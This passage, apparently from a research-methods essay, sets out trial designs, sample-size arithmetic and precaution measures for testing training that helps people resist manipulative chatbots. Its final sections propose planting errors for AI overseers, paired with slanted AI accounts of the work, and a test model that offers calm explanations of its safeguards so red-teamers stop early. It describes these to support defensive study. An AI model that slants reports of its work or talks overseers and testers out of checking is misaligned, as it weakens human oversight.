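Four averages now contribute random error instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting a 3-point difference between the differences takes about 2,007 people in each of four cells, or 8,028 in total. Comparing the manipulative chatbot with the neutral one takes just as many, unless the researchers assume that training doesn't affect how ratings change after a neutral conversation.

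These figures assume the course has no effect on honest persuasion. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, the required sample grows quickly when a second condition weakens an effect rather than eliminating it. If the course reduced the honest chatbot's influence by 0.9 points and the manipulative one's by 3, the difference would be 2.1 points, and each cell would need about 4,096 people.

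The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that a trial with 80% power for its main effect has only 10% power for a difference between differences half that size. The few results that reach significance will exaggerate the true difference more than threefold on average. A small trial that reported a large gain in discernment would therefore deserve suspicion.

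Crossing all three lessons with all three conversations makes nine cells, which would need 18,063 participants at 2,007 each, more than Akbulut and colleagues recruited for nine studies. If a fifth of participants missed the follow-up, researchers would have to start with about 2,509 per cell. If they adjusted for people's initial ratings, and those ratings explained a fifth of the variation in shifts, about 1,606 per cell would be enough instead of 2,007. A cheaper first trial could leave out the demonstration and the neutral conversation.

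Changes in the overconfidence gap are even harder to detect because predictions vary too. If predictions have a standard deviation of 10 points and as many people predict as talk, detecting a 3-point change in the gap would take 1,178 talkers and 1,178 predictors per group. Detecting the 1-point increase in the invented example from the first section would take about 10,600 of each per group.

By contrast, detecting the 4-point fall in predicted shift in the same example would take only 98 predictors per group. A trial of realistic size can easily show that a course has raised people's confidence, but it is much harder to establish whether their resistance has risen as much. A non-significant change in the gap is therefore not good evidence that the course didn't cause overconfidence.

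### What overconfidence can cost

In another invented example, a manipulative chatbot leads 20% of untrained people to a bad decision. Half of all untrained people get a second check before acting, and the check always catches the mistake. Training lowers the share who are misled to 17%, but it also makes people feel safer, so only 35% of them get a check.

| | Misled | Get a second check | Misled and unchecked |
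|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Trained | 17% | 35% | 11% |

The course made people harder to fool, but it left slightly more of them worse off. It would have helped overall if at least 41% had still got a check.

The result depends on how well checks work. If they caught only 60% of mistakes, 14.0% of untrained people and 13.4% of trained people would come to harm, and the course would be worth having. In this example, the lost checks outweigh the gain in resistance only if checks catch more than about 74% of mistakes. The example also assumes that misled people are as likely to check as everyone else. They may be less likely to, since they believe what the chatbot told them, so researchers should record who checks as well as how many people do.

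A trial would need about 170 people per group to detect the fall in checking from 50% to 35%, about 2,600 to detect the fall in susceptibility, and about 13,400 to detect the small rise in unchecked harm. Researchers who can't afford the largest trial should at least measure precautions, because a large drop would be an early sign of possible harm.

### Paying for a second opinion

People may say they feel vulnerable and still act as if nothing could fool them. The precautions they take are better evidence of their confidence than what they say, especially if those precautions cost money.

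In one version, participants choose between two invented products after talking to the chatbot, and earn $5 if they choose the better one. Before the choice becomes final, they can buy the verdict of an independent expert who knows the answer. Each participant states the most she would pay. A computer then draws a random price, and she buys the verdict at that price if it is no higher than her limit. She gains nothing by understating her limit, because it affects whether she buys but not the price.

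Her limit suggests how likely she thinks she is to be wrong:

believed chance of being wrong = highest price she would pay / $5

Suppose untrained people offer $1.00 on average, which implies they see a 20% chance of choosing wrongly, and 20% of them do. Trained people offer 25 cents, which implies 5%, but 17% of them choose wrongly. Their lower risk justified offering less, but only down to 85 cents. A fall in precautions is evidence of overconfidence only when it is larger than the fall in risk.

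Some people will offer too little for a verdict because they dislike fees or enjoy a gamble. Random assignment should spread them evenly across the groups, so the difference between groups is more trustworthy than the amount either group offers. The chance to buy a verdict could also make people suspicious of the chatbot, so it should come after they have rated their belief and made a first choice. People who talked to the honest chatbot should get the same chance. If training makes them buy more verdicts too, it has increased their general distrust.

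Akbulut and colleagues let participants in the finance studies ask for a professional adviser who would help them apply the strategy they had just chosen. Asking for one was therefore a sign of commitment to the strategy, and the researchers counted it that way. To measure caution, the study would have to offer an adviser who would review the strategy and could reject it.

Other precautions take effort rather than money. Researchers could record whether people keep optional warning labels switched on, how soon they leave the conversation, or whether they open the sources behind a claim. In the unannounced follow-up, these records would show whether trained people have become less careful in ordinary use. Researchers should publish in advance which precautions they will count, so that they can't later pick whichever one happened to fall.

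### Planted cases for red-teamers and overseers

Overseers judge outputs that may be right or wrong, so researchers can plant cases with known answers and count mistakes directly. They could train half the overseers now and give the other half the same training later, then mix planted errors into everyone's ordinary work. Each overseer would predict how many planted errors she will catch in a batch. The overseers should know that tests occur, but not when, and somebody must remove the planted errors before they cause harm.

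Overseers can miss an error without being manipulated. To measure manipulation, the researchers would attach a plain account of the AI's work to half of the planted errors, chosen at random, and a slanted account to the rest. If overseers catch 70% of errors with the plain account and 55% with the slanted one, the slant lowers their detection rate by 15 percentage points.

One overseer's results are still imprecise. If she would catch 60% of errors in the long run, she could easily catch 8 to 16 in a batch of 20. Even with 50 errors of each kind, the estimated drop in her catch rate from slanted accounts would be uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way. Planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, because overseers who see them constantly will be unusually alert. If 5% of cases contain planted errors, planting 100 errors requires 2,000 cases.

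Nor can researchers make up for a shortage of overseers by giving each one more cases. Judgments by the same person resemble one another, so they add less information than judgments by different people. The usual correction is:

effective number of judgments = total judgments / [1 + (cases per person − 1) × *r*]

Here *r* is the correlation between one person's judgments. If 40 overseers each judge 50 planted cases and *r* is 0.1, their 2,000 judgments provide about as much information as 340 independent ones for comparing trained with untrained overseers. A single company could therefore detect a large effect of training but would probably have to pool its results with other companies' to detect a modest one.

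Overseers already take precautions as part of their job, so researchers can record how often overseers open the full log instead of relying on the AI's summary, pass a case to a colleague, or mark it as undecided. If a trained overseer predicts catching 19 of 20 manipulation attempts, catches 13, and rarely opens the log, that is a better reason to change the course than any answer to a questionnaire.

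For red-teamers, the planted case would be a model with a known flaw that a persistent tester can find. One version would give brief refusals. Another would add calm, plausible explanations of why its safeguards are sound, to test whether these explanations persuade people to stop early. The researchers would record how many attempts each red-teamer makes and whether she finds the flaw. Before learning the answer, she would estimate the chance that she had missed something and decide whether to use part of her allotted time to have a colleague repeat the test.
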